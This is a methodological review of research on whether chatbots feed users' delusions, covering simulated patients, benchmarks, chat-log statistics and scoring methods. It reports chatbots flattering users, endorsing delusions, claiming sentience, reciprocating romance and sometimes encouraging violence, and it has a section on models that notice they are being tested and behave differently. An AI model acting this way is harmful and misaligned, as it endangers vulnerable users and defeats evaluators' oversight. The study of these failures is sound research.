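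The researchers found the first reply in a conversation to score at least 7 out of 10 on an LLM judge's rating of concerning behaviour. They then rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer and had the chatbot answer both versions. The calmer message led to much less concerning replies. Because the chatbot also answered the original message again, regression to the mean can't explain the difference.

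A second experiment replaced the concerning reply itself with a safer one, then continued the conversation from both the original and the replacement. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning in the branch with the safer reply. Over the next five turns, its replies in that branch scored about 0.4 points lower, and the gap did not shrink significantly. That is a small effect on a 10-point scale, but it came from changing a single message, and the simulated user was still trying to provoke a bad reply, which would tend to narrow the gap. But the judge could read the earlier conversation, so the original bad reply may have led it to score later ones more harshly.

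The safer reply could have had a lasting effect in two ways. The chatbot had it in its history when it wrote later replies, and the user's next messages responded to it. To separate these effects, the experimenter could add a third branch that contains the safer reply but keeps the user's later messages from the original branch. Li and colleagues used this method when they edited one reply in a task conversation and had the model rewrite the rest. An improvement in the third branch could not come from the user's reactions. Any further improvement when the user could react would come from feedback.

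### Simulated users built from Reddit posts

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with a chatbot make a user's language more delusional. It used Reddit posts from April 2019, before ChatGPT existed. One group consisted of 1,166 people who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. The researchers matched them with people who wrote in similar ways but posted in forums about subjects such as cooking and engineering.

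GPT-5-nano imitated each person after reading five of their posts. These simulated users talked for 34 turns with either GPT-5, a small Llama model or a small Qwen model. A classifier trained to distinguish posts from the two kinds of forum scored every turn from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.018 to 0.021 per turn for users based on the first group and fell by 0.012 to 0.014 for the others.

This comparison can't show that the chatbots caused the rise, because the groups had different users. GPT-5-nano might have gradually exaggerated the style of the five posts whatever the chatbot wrote. A chatbot that only acknowledged each message would have been a useful baseline.

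Another test is more informative because it changed the chatbot. The researchers added the score of the user's latest message to the chatbot's prompt. With the same kind of user, the score fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn instead of rising, so the chatbot's replies affected the course of these simulated conversations. It is less clear how much they affected the user, because the classifier scored every turn, including the chatbot's, so part of the fall may come from the chatbot's more cautious wording.

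The score is also a rough measure of delusion, because some of the forums were about daydreaming or feeling detached from one's body, which are different from holding a false belief. Shimgekar and colleagues warn that the rise may partly come from two language models reinforcing each other.

### What follows what in real conversations

Real chat logs avoid that problem, but nobody controlled what either side wrote. Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. They used a language model to check the messages for 28 features. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, most often because they restated and built on what the user had said. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it.

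In the logs, some kinds of message tend to follow others. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When romantic interest appeared on either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Romantic replies may keep people talking, but someone who is already attached to a chatbot will probably both write romantic messages and stay longer, even if the replies make no difference.

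When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or helped with it in 33.3%. These percentages come from only 82 user messages, and they don't measure whether the replies changed what the users thought or did.

### Four paths of influence

Mehta and colleagues used nearly the same logs to estimate how each side's messages predict its own later messages and the other side's. A language model first classified each message, marking 28.6% of chatbot messages and 15.3% of user messages as endorsing a delusion, or about 22% of all messages. Moore and colleagues found signs of delusion, a broader category, in more than 45% of messages.

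The statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. For the chatbot, the equation is

log-odds = α + β₁ × z₁ + β₂ × z₂

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding to them multiplies the odds. The baseline is α, while z₁ and z₂ represent the remaining influence of the user's and the chatbot's earlier delusional messages. A similar equation predicts the user's next message. These z values are the "latent states" of the model, since nobody can observe them directly. Each one changes according to

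new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + n)

where n is the number of new delusional messages on that path. The size of β determines how strong the influence is, and λ determines how fast it fades.

The following factors, which come from the researchers' average estimates, show how much one delusional message multiplies the odds that a later message will also endorse a delusion. "Third message" means the third one from the side whose behaviour the equation predicts.

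| Path | Next message | Third message | Fifth message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 3.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| User to own later messages | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The chance of a delusional reply rises sharply after a user's delusional message, but the effect has almost disappeared two replies later. The chatbot's own messages have a weaker immediate effect that lasts much longer, so it can accumulate. If a chatbot endorsed a delusion in every message, the influence of its own words would eventually multiply the odds of a delusional reply by more than 50 (an increase of about 4.0 in log-odds). The influence of a user who did the same would level off at a fivefold increase in the odds (1.6 in log-odds).

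On average, the chatbot's influence on itself added 1.09 to the log-odds, and each of the other paths added between 0.24 and 0.39. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the user tends to trigger sudden increases in delusional content, which the chatbot then sustains. The chatbot's influence on itself was larger partly because it endorsed delusions so often, and a path accumulates more influence when more delusional messages enter it.

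A chatbot can repeat and extend its earlier claims without any reaction from the user, so testers could measure this tendency with a scripted user whose messages are fixed in advance. If the chatbot's influence on its own later messages is as strong as the estimates suggest, scripted conversations can reveal much of what keeps a delusional exchange going, but they would still miss the chatbot's effect on the user.

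### Whether the estimates are causal

The model with influence in both directions fits better, which means that the chatbot's messages help to predict what the user writes next. Statisticians call this Granger causality. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker than causation in the ordinary sense, because something else may affect both the chatbot's message and the user's.

Suppose a user is convinced of a secret mission but writes only "you know what I mean". The message doesn't state the belief, so it counts as non-delusional. The chatbot's reply spells out the mission, so it counts as delusional. The user then writes about the mission too. In the data, the chatbot seems to have influenced the user, although it may only have put into words what the user already believed.

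The estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself could also be too high. If a user gives the chatbot a role in their first message, that instruction may affect its replies for the next hundred turns. The statistical model lets the user's influence fade at only one rate, which turned out to be fast, so the instruction's lasting effect may be included in the estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself. A saved memory or a system prompt could inflate the estimate in the same way.

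The researchers' labelling method adds to the problem. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, and gave it the three preceding messages as context. For a chatbot message, these usually include the chatbot's previous reply, so one delusional reply could make the next look delusional too. The labels were also somewhat less accurate for users' messages than for chatbots', which would tend to weaken the estimated influence of users.

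The sample may also exaggerate the influence of chatbots on users, because everyone in it had reported a harmful experience. Someone who read the same replies and dismissed them would have had no reason to donate their logs.

Researchers can test the chatbot's influence on itself without putting anyone at risk. They could take a logged conversation, replace the chatbot's earlier endorsements with neutral replies, keep the user's messages, and see whether the next reply changes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that in ordinary conversations, errors and habits of style can spread from a model's earlier replies to later ones. But it also found that replacing all earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often left the quality of the next reply unchanged. The strength of the model's influence on itself in delusional conversations is still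 uncertain.

The chatbot's influence on the user is harder to test. Mehta and colleagues say it would be unethical to provoke long delusional episodes in an experiment. Their data also cover only what people wrote, and a user can stop mentioning a belief without giving it up. Their statistical model resets all influence to zero when a new conversation begins, so it can't detect a belief that grows from one day to the next.

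### Changes over four weeks

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how a chatbot's behaviour changes over a longer period. They analysed conversations between 110 people and a GPT-4.1 chatbot with memory across sessions. Each person talked to it once a week for four weeks. A language model sorted the user messages into five categories, such as inner distress or a statement of belief, and the replies into seven, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement with a belief.

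The researchers then estimated the chatbot's response policy, meaning the probability of each kind of reply after each kind of message. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the rewards that would best explain a system's behaviour. On new conversations, this method predicted replies about as well overall as counting which replies followed which messages, but it did better in rare situations.

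After messages about inner distress, the chance that the model asked a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or roughly 25 points between the first week and the fourth. The chance that it set a boundary, referred the user elsewhere or challenged what the user had said rose by about 4 points a week. Boundaries accounted for 55% of this rise, referrals for 37% and challenges for only 8%.

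The chatbot became more distant from distressed users, which is a different pattern from a delusional spiral. This wasn't because users mentioned distress more often. The mix of user messages stayed about the same over the four weeks, and the decline in questions remained when the researchers held that mix at its first-week level.

The messages within a category may still have changed. Someone who explained a family conflict in the first week might mention it only briefly in the third, when the chatbot's memory would already contain the details, so asking fewer questions could be sensible. The chatbot's previous reply also helped predict its next one, even after accounting for the user's latest message, which fits the idea that chatbots influence themselves.

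Chu and colleagues also analysed conversations donated by users of two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI. After messages about inner distress, GPT-4.1 gave practical advice 30 percentage points more often than Replika and 25 points more often than Character.AI. But the apps had different users, who chose which conversations to share, so the gaps can't be attributed to the chatbots alone.

The four-week study had no comparison group either, so its results can't show whether the memory, the users or something else caused the change. Giving memory to a random half of the participants would have shown how much of the change depended on it.

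## Simulating distressed users

Researchers can switch on a memory feature for half of a study's participants without much risk, but it would be too dangerous to assign people who are becoming delusional to a chatbot that might agree with them. Most experiments on delusion therefore replace the person with a script, an actor or another language model.

Simulation also makes experiments larger and easier to repeat. Weilnhammer and colleagues needed 810 conversations to test nine chatbots, and recruiting suitable patients for all of them would have been close to impossible. A simulated user can also have the same first conversation with every chatbot, which a real person can't do because they remember the earlier ones.

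In the notation for the conversation loop, the experimenter replaces the person P with a simulator Q:

uₜ₊₁ ~ Q(hₜ, aₜ)

The chatbot in the experiment is real, and only the users are simulated. Anything the experiment shows about how users respond, and so about feedback between user and chatbot, depends on how closely the simulated users' behavior (Q) matches that of real users (P).

### From fixed scripts to role-play

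The simplest simulator is a fixed script. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso et al., 2025) introduced Psychosis-Bench, for which a clinician wrote 16 conversations with 12 user messages each. In the first three messages the user is lonely, curious or anxious. In the next three they start to see patterns and voice delusional ideas. By messages 7 to 9 the belief has hardened and the user is withdrawing from other people, and in the last three they ask for help with acting on it.

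Each script has an explicit version, in which the user openly states the delusion and the harmful plan, and an implicit version that disguises both as ordinary requests. In one implicit script, a user forming a cult asks about running a commune, then requests a sample membership agreement under which members pool their assets.

Most live tests use a prompted persona instead. The experimenter describes a person, and a language model replies to the chatbot as that person. In Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech, Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. In the version that Kirgis and colleagues adapted, five of the 14 opening messages showed signs of mania or psychosis, five were about conspiracies, and four covered subjects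 such as AI consciousness.

VERA-MH, from the mental health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which one model plays the user and a second scores each conversation against criteria from clinicians. The chatbot's rating combines these scores. The user personas in *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) differ in risk factors, demographic characteristics and how openly they disclose suicidal thoughts.

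A persona can also include a schedule, like the rising distress in *Lost in Delusion*, or a goal. Weilnhammer and colleagues told their simulated users to stay in character while trying to draw out a safety failure, and the conversation ended early if the simulator judged that it had succeeded. Simulated users like these are designed to find weaknesses and aren't meant to represent the average patient.

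In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) added a check on every message. They tested the companion app Replika with nine personas, who had conditions such as depression or an eating disorder or belonged to the incel community. A clinical psychologist chose the persona descriptions. Before each message went to Replika, a second program scored it from 0 to 1 on how well it fitted the persona, the scenario and the recent conversation. If the score was below 0.8, the simulator rewrote the message, up to twice.

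People can also play the user, as the researcher who posed as "Lee" did for Nicholls and colleagues. A person can respond to surprises with human judgement, but the work is slow, and a healthy person pretending to be ill may not respond as a patient would. Psychologists use this difference to develop tests for faked symptoms. As *The Average Patient* (2026) explains, they compare genuine patients with healthy people told to feign illness.

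### SimAI's network of symptoms

Researchers can also train a model to write like a patient. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) did this using network theory, an idea from psychiatry that treats a mental disorder as a set of symptoms and circumstances that keep each other going. For example, anxiety may lead someone to avoid talking about their troubles, which isolates them and makes the anxiety worse.

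In SimAI, each patient has a network whose points are outside events, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and bodily sensations. Arrows show which points cause, trigger or reinforce others. One arrow might run from anxiety to difficulty concentrating, while a two-way arrow connects missing work with hearing voices. The researchers built the simulator in four steps:

1. They took 516 published psychotherapy cases and used GPT-5 to expand each into six patient profiles, 3,096 in all.
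2. They trained a model called the Observer to turn a profile into a network. It learned first from networks that GPT-5 had written, and then from a reward that favoured plausible connections.
3. They marked between 1% and 16% of the connections in each network as hidden at the start. Clinicians had defined which connections patients might not recognise or report. A hidden connection can become active when the conversation touches on it.
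4. They trained a second model, the Actor, to write the patient's messages from the network. The Actor held several conversations with a simulated therapist, and the Observer drew up a new network from each transcript. Training then favoured the conversations whose new network was most like the original.

Because the reward in the last step doesn't depend on particular wording, the same patient can talk in many different ways.

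Thirty mental health professionals and trainees compared SimAI with three other simulators. Each wrote a profile of a patient with a condition they knew how to treat, then interviewed all four simulators playing that patient for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, SimAI had the highest average ratings for authenticity (4.60), resemblance (4.47), readiness for use in training (4.40) and whether the participant would recommend it for novices (4.20). One participant praised the short, exhausted answers of a severely depressed patient, such as "Numb" and "Not sure". SimAI scored lower than the best of the other simulators on staying in role (3.87 against 4.47), perhaps because a patient who behaves in more varied ways seems less consistent. It was also slightly less challenging to interview (3.63 against 3.90).

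These ratings are encouraging for training clinicians, but they don't show how a SimAI patient should respond to a sycophantic chatbot. The participants interviewed the patients as a therapist would, about their problems, symptoms and daily lives, and didn't test how a patient reacts to flattery or to someone who agrees with a delusion.

A related weakness of the training method is that a high score shows only that the Actor expressed its network. As Li, Narang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the network describes how a real patient's mind works. Much of what the Observer learned came from GPT-5, so the networks may partly reflect what a language model treats as psychologically plausible.

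### Three kinds of realism

Researchers need to check three things about a simulated user's messages: whether they look like a real person's, whether they express the symptoms the experimenter intended, and whether they change in response to the chatbot's replies as a real person's would. Each needs its own check because a simulator may do well on one and badly on another. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) does this in part, with a form that separately rates patient-like language, fidelity to the original case and the pace of disclosure.

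There is good evidence that simulated users can look real. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 clinicians rate 488 exchanges. The clinicians judged that 44% read as genuine, 36% were broadly plausible, and 1% were clearly artificial. But *The Average Patient* points out that tests of plausibility don't compare a simulator's answers with those of real people. Automated ratings of realism are also unreliable. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated patients with depression, cites earlier work in which scores from LLM judges and experts showed opposite trends.

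Getting simulated users to express the right symptoms is harder. When clinicians read VERA-MH conversations for *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the user's suicide risk usually matched the level in the prompt. The user's openness about that risk matched the prompt exactly in only a minority of cases, although most mismatches were by a single category. These mismatches are a serious problem for a test meant to compare open users with guarded ones.

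Juneja and Lomidze had their personas fill in standard questionnaires for conditions such as depression and anxiety, and every persona scored in the severe or clinical range. This shows that the simulator can complete a questionnaire as a severely ill person might, but not that its messages in a long conversation resemble that person's.

Neither kind of evidence shows whether a simulated user reacts realistically. In the following invented example, the chatbot agrees with a delusion half the time and questions it the other half. The table gives the percentage of next messages in which the user expresses the delusion more strongly than before.

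| | After agreement | After questioning | Average | Effect of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Simulator A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Simulator B | 90% | 10% | 50% | 80 points |

All three escalate equally often on average, and a clinician might find their messages equally convincing. With simulator A, a live conversation is no better than a script, because the replies don't affect the simulated user. Simulator B exaggerates the effect of agreement fourfold. An experiment on feedback needs a simulator that matches real users in the last column. Comparing how two models reply to a given kind of message requires only that the messages be realistic.

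### Simulated customers and real ones

The most detailed comparisons of simulated users with people come from ordinary tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles requests about flights and shop orders while a language model plays the customer. The study compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing the customer in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

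For each behaviour, they calculated

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the rate among people. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a similarity of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a similarity of 7. On an overall index that also covered task outcomes and users' ratings of the agent, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with other people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

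The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and were less likely to accuse the agent when something went wrong. This made the agent's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but in up to 77.8% with simulators, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to this "easy mode". They also tried prompting GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study. Some behaviours became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a test on 50 tasks.

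Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, used a framework called realsim to test simulators against about 1,000 real chatbot conversations from 16 areas. Each simulated user pursued the same task as a real one. The simulated users gave more positive feedback, expressed more joy and revealed more about themselves than the real users did. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The table shows results for simulators given either a plain prompt to act as a human user or a persona suited to the task. The disclosure gap measures how far a simulator differs from real users in mentioning personal matters such as health, relationships and plans, with 0 being a perfect match.

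| Simulator | Words, plain prompt | Words, persona | Disclosure gap, plain prompt | Disclosure gap, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 418 | 524 | 49.6 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 | 412 | 57.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 2,102 | 58.0 | 91.5 |

The persona made all three simulators less realistic on both measures, probably because they worked its details into their messages. Simulations of distressed users depend on detailed personas, so they may be unrealistic for the same reason. UserLM, a small model trained on real users' messages, had a disclosure gap of only 22.7. But some of its training data came from the same collection as the test conversations, and it did not reproduce how the expression of sadness varies by subject.

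A simulator might be realistic in each conversation and still represent too few kinds of people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks. The researchers had a language model describe how the user behaved in each conversation, sorted the descriptions into 500 groups, and compared the share of real and simulated conversations in each group. On a measure where 0 means identical shares, two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing, while the best simulators differed from real users by about 0.25 on coding and 0.41 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best on coding, missed terse, businesslike users and produced too many friendly ones who said thank you and goodbye.

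We can only infer that these faults carry over to distressed users, because only 62 of realsim's conversations concerned mental health and the people in the τ-bench study were themselves acting out a customer's instructions. Some faults may be worse in simulations of distress, since a frightened or depressed person may find it even harder to explain a problem clearly. Others may matter less. For example, someone in a manic episode may write a lot, so a wordy simulator could resemble them more than it resembles an airline customer.

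But *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) reports similar problems in simulated patients, most commonly oversharing and too little variety. *PSI-Bench* is a closer comparison than customer service because it measures simulators against real conversations with patients who have depression.

The comparisons also measure users' overall behavior, not their reactions to particular replies. Zhou and colleagues counted angry or accusing words across all messages, not only those sent after the agent made a mistake, and they caution that the result doesn't show how users respond to a specific failure. A simulator could therefore score well in all three studies and still be like simulator A or B in the invented example.

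### Users who are too clear and too agreeable

Simulated users who describe their symptoms clearly can hide a model-level weakness. In Psychosis-Bench, Au Yeung and colleagues counted how many of the last six replies in each conversation suggested professional or other support. Across eight models, the average was 2.89 with explicit scripts and 1.55 with implicit ones. If a simulator portrays a guarded user as open, a model that misses subtle signs of danger will look safer than it is, and models that differ mainly in how well they detect those signs will look more alike.

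A cooperative user can bias estimates of interaction-level effects in either direction. Spiral-Bench's seeker is easily influenced by design, so it may adopt a strange idea that most people would dismiss, which inflates the effect. A different cooperative user might agree to see a doctor as soon as the chatbot suggests it, which ends the spiral too early and hides the effect. Polite users also put less pressure on a chatbot that has just disagreed with them, so a test with such users can miss a model-level weakness, such as giving in when someone becomes angry or pleads.

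The simulator's safety training can make the user it plays milder. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o refused to play users sinking into psychosis, while Grok 4 agreed. Juneja and Lomidze tried seven models and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash partly because it didn't interrupt the role-play with refusals.

A simulator's refusal is easy to see, but it is harder to detect a simulator that accepts the role and makes the user more hopeful or more willing to seek help than the persona calls for. The tested model then never receives the difficult messages, which hides model-level failures. If the simulated user recovers whatever the chatbot writes, the test also hides interaction-level harm. Choosing the simulator least likely to refuse reduces this problem, but it may favour models that exaggerate the illness.

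### Users whose course is fixed

A timetable makes models easier to compare, because every model faces a user who is about equally ill at each stage. But it distorts evidence about feedback. If the user becomes more delusional on schedule, the chatbot's replies may get worse from turn to turn even though they don't influence the user. This can look like a spiral and inflate estimates of the interaction-level effect. A comparison between two chatbots instead understates the effect, because the results leave out the benefit of the better chatbot's earlier replies.

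The simulated users' goals create a similar difficulty. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, and more steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. Their simulated users were trying to provoke such behaviour, so part of the increase may come from messages that became better at provoking it. The increase doesn't show that ordinary users would lead the same chatbots to give worse and worse replies. The researchers' separate experiments, which changed single messages, are better evidence about influence because the user had the same goal in both versions of the conversation.

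Without a timetable or a goal, a persona may drift. Zhou and colleagues found that some simulators confused the roles, such as a "customer" that opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. A simulated patient that slides into an assistant's helpful tone will seem to recover. The experimenter might then credit the chatbot and miss a harmful interaction-level effect.

The check that Juneja and Lomidze used should reduce drift, but it may also remove changes that the assistant's replies caused. Suppose a supportive reply leads a hopeless user to write something slightly hopeful. The checking program could score this message as out of character and have the simulator rewrite it, which would hide the effect of the reply. To find out, researchers could test whether rewrites are more common after supportive replies than after harmful ones.

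### Too few kinds of user

Running one persona a thousand times gives a precise estimate for that persona but no information about anyone else. This can hide a statistical interaction between the model and the kind of user. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best average scores of the eight models on Psychosis-Bench in September 2025, but it had done poorly on Spiral-Bench a month earlier, so a tester who used only one of these benchmarks would have reached a misleading conclusion. Psychosis-Bench's users are often lonely or anxious, while Spiral-Bench's seeker is mainly curious. The model may have been better at recognising delusions in people who were visibly struggling, though the tests also differed in format and scoring.

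SimAI was designed to produce more variety from the same description. In a test with 45 short patient profiles, Li, Narang and colleagues had each simulator play every patient four times. SimAI's patients varied more between runs than those of three earlier simulators. They matched their profiles slightly less well than the patients of two of those simulators, scoring 0.94 against 0.97 and 0.99. But variety is useful only if it covers the ways real patients differ, which the test couldn't check because it included no real patients.

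Personas based on famous cases add another bias. The scenarios in Psychosis-Bench and the personas in *Lost in Delusion* both reflect published reports. A model trained after those reports appeared may have learned to recognise a user who thinks reality is a simulation, but not one with a less familiar delusion. This would hide a model-level weakness and make newer models look better than older ones. Au Yeung and colleagues have also published their scripts, which may end up in later training data. Newspapers and courts deal mainly with conversations that went badly, so personas based on their reports may also overstate how often conversations with typical vulnerable users spiral.

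If the simulator and the tested model come from the same company, they may share a style and similar tendencies to agree. Each could then be more likely to continue what the other has started, which would inflate estimates of mutual influence. Shared training could also make the simulated user easier for the tested model to handle, which would hide the model's weaknesses and distort the ranking.

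Weilnhammer and colleagues used a Claude model to play their users, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out safest. To check whether the shared model family explained this, they repeated Sonnet's test with GPT-5 as both simulator and judge. Sonnet's score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.90, on a scale that starts at 1. That was still below the 3.02 that GPT-5, the next-best model, had scored in the original test. The researchers conclude that a shared model family doesn't explain Claude's lead.

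The check supports that conclusion but doesn't settle it, because they reran only Claude. With GPT-5 as simulator and judge, the tested GPT-5 might also have scored lower than 3.02. They would need to rerun every model to know whether the ranking holds. Because they replaced the simulator and the judge together, the rise in Claude's score could have come from either change.

### Models that notice the test

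A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. If it becomes more careful, the test hides a model-level weakness. In a live test, the more careful replies could also calm the simulated user, so the measured interaction-level effect would be too small as well. If only some of the models notice the test, their ranking may reflect how well they recognise tests rather than how they treat users. A model could also take a dramatic story for fiction and play along, which would make it look more dangerous than it is with real people.

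Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognised that it was taking part in an automated audit. That is reassuring, but a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

Simulated conversations do contain such signs. Mehri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell real users from simulated ones using descriptions of their behaviour. It classified 91% to almost 100% of conversations correctly, depending on the simulator. A chatbot talking to a simulated patient may not recognise the simulation as reliably, because the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled examples and the tasks were coding and writing. Still, the result shows that a conversation can look natural to a human reader and be easy to identify as artificial.

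Researchers could measure whether the tested model recognises simulated users by showing it a mixture of real and simulated conversations and asking which are real. They could then compare its behaviour in the simulated conversations it identifies correctly with its behaviour in those it mistakes for real. If it behaves better when it identifies the simulation, awareness may be affecting the result. The comparison wouldn't prove this, since the more obvious simulations may also contain clearer signs of illness. A stronger test would rewrite the user's messages to sound more natural while keeping the symptoms the same.

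### Checking a simulator

Researchers can reduce these problems by testing the simulator before they use it to test chatbots. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Decide what the experiment should show. Comparing models requires realistic messages, while measuring feedback also requires realistic reactions.
2. Collect real conversations, with consent, from the kind of people the simulator is supposed to represent. Use some people's conversations to improve the simulator and keep other people's for checking it.
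3. Compare real and simulated users on message length, disclosure, disagreement and variety. Compare two groups of real users in the same way, to show how much difference is normal.
4. Test the simulator's reactions to different replies.
5. Repeat the chatbot test with other simulators, and repeat a smaller part of it with people.

For the last step, the other simulators should differ from the original. Mehri and colleagues found that many of their 24 simulators behaved alike and that the most similar pairs tended to come from the same model family. If three such simulators produce the same ranking, they may agree only because they share the same faults. A simulator trained on people's messages is a better check. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained chatbots by having them talk to simulated users,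 then tested them with 283 people. One chatbot trained with a role-playing model earned higher scores from LLM judges for its conversations with that model, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time. When the simulator had been trained on real messages, people preferred the resulting chatbot 58% of the time. The first chatbot also did much worse with this more realistic simulator, so swapping simulators revealed a problem that also appeared with people.

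Some evidence suggests that models rank similarly on delusion whether the user is simulated or played by a person. Li, Narang and colleagues used 42 SimAI users to test GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in long conversations, with Nicholls and colleagues' scoring system. GPT-4o was the riskiest and Claude the safest, as they had been after the full conversation with "Lee", a user played by a person. But three models have only six possible orders, so two unrelated tests would agree one time in six. Both tests also gave the models conversation histories they hadn't written, so the agreement supports a model-level difference but provides little evidence about feedback.

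Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing models broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area, and reporting whether the models' ranking stays the same. In tests involving delusions, clinicians could play the users in the smaller set. They would still be acting, but their mistakes would probably differ from a language model's.

A stable ranking is not enough to support a claim about feedback, because all the simulators could react to flattery in the same unrealistic way. Researchers could test this by taking donated chat logs, stopping each one just after a chatbot's reply, and having the simulator write the user's next message. They would then compare that message with what the person actually wrote, analyzing replies that endorsed the delusion separately from replies that questioned it. If people escalated 20 percentage points more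 often after endorsement than after questioning, and the simulator did so 80 points more often, the simulator's reaction to endorsement would be far too strong.

The simulator and the person would be answering the same replies, so differences in how the conversations began couldn't explain the gap. But the test works only for replies that chatbots have given. Most chatbot messages in the logs Moore and colleagues studied were sycophantic, so such logs may contain few examples of how a deluded person responds when a chatbot disagrees.

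## Scoring behaviour over many turns

When researchers rate a conversation with 20 replies, they get 20 scores for each behaviour. To compare models or users, they have to reduce those scores to one or two numbers per conversation. They can do this in several sensible ways, which can lead to different conclusions about whether a model's failures depend on the user.

### Five scores for the same conversation

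Suppose a chatbot writes ten replies in each of two conversations. In the first conversation, it endorses the user's delusion for four replies and then stops. In the second, it doesn't endorse the delusion until the seventh reply, then continues to do so through the tenth.

| Score | Conversation that improves | Conversation that worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad replies | 40% | 40% |
| Any bad reply | Yes | Yes |
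| First bad reply | 1st | 7th |
| Slope | −14.5 points per reply | +14.5 points per reply |
| Recovery | At the 5th reply | None by the end |

The slope belongs to the straight line that best fits the ten replies. If yₜ is 1 when reply t is bad and 0 when it is good, the slope of the worsening conversation is

Σ (t − 5.5) × yₜ ÷ Σ (t − 5.5)² = 12 ÷ 82.5 = 0.145

The share of bad replies cannot distinguish the two conversations. The conversation that gets worse scores better on time to first failure, because its first bad reply comes later.

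Kirgis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested the ChatGPT app. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost the same average score for referring users to outside help, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased and peaked near the end. The difference between the models therefore depended on the turn, a statistical interaction that disappears in the averages. GPT-5's pattern is probably safer, because a user who keeps escalating needs more help later. The exact shape of the curves is uncertain, though, because each model had only 14 conversations.

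A slope can also miss how behaviour changed during a conversation. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o calmed the user for five turns and recommended professional help, then began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh. A straight line would show that this conversation got worse, but not that the change was sudden. If a chatbot goes wrong mid-conversation and then recovers, the slope may be close to zero.

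### Waiting for something that may never happen

The timing of an event is often more informative than a slope. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day, from a fictional man who moves from odd experiences to psychotic ideas. Four psychology students rated every reply from 1 (naive engagement) to 4 (a settled view of the situation as a mental health problem). The researchers recorded when a model first reached 3, which they call clinical framing, and when it first stayed at 4 for at least three days. They also counted the days on which it advised the man to limit or stop using the chatbot. The table shows six of the models.

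| Model | First clinical framing | Stable from | Days advising less chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Day 3 | Day 5 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Day 5 | Day 10 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Day 7 | Day 21 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Day 22 | Day 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 3 | Day 26 | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | 0 |

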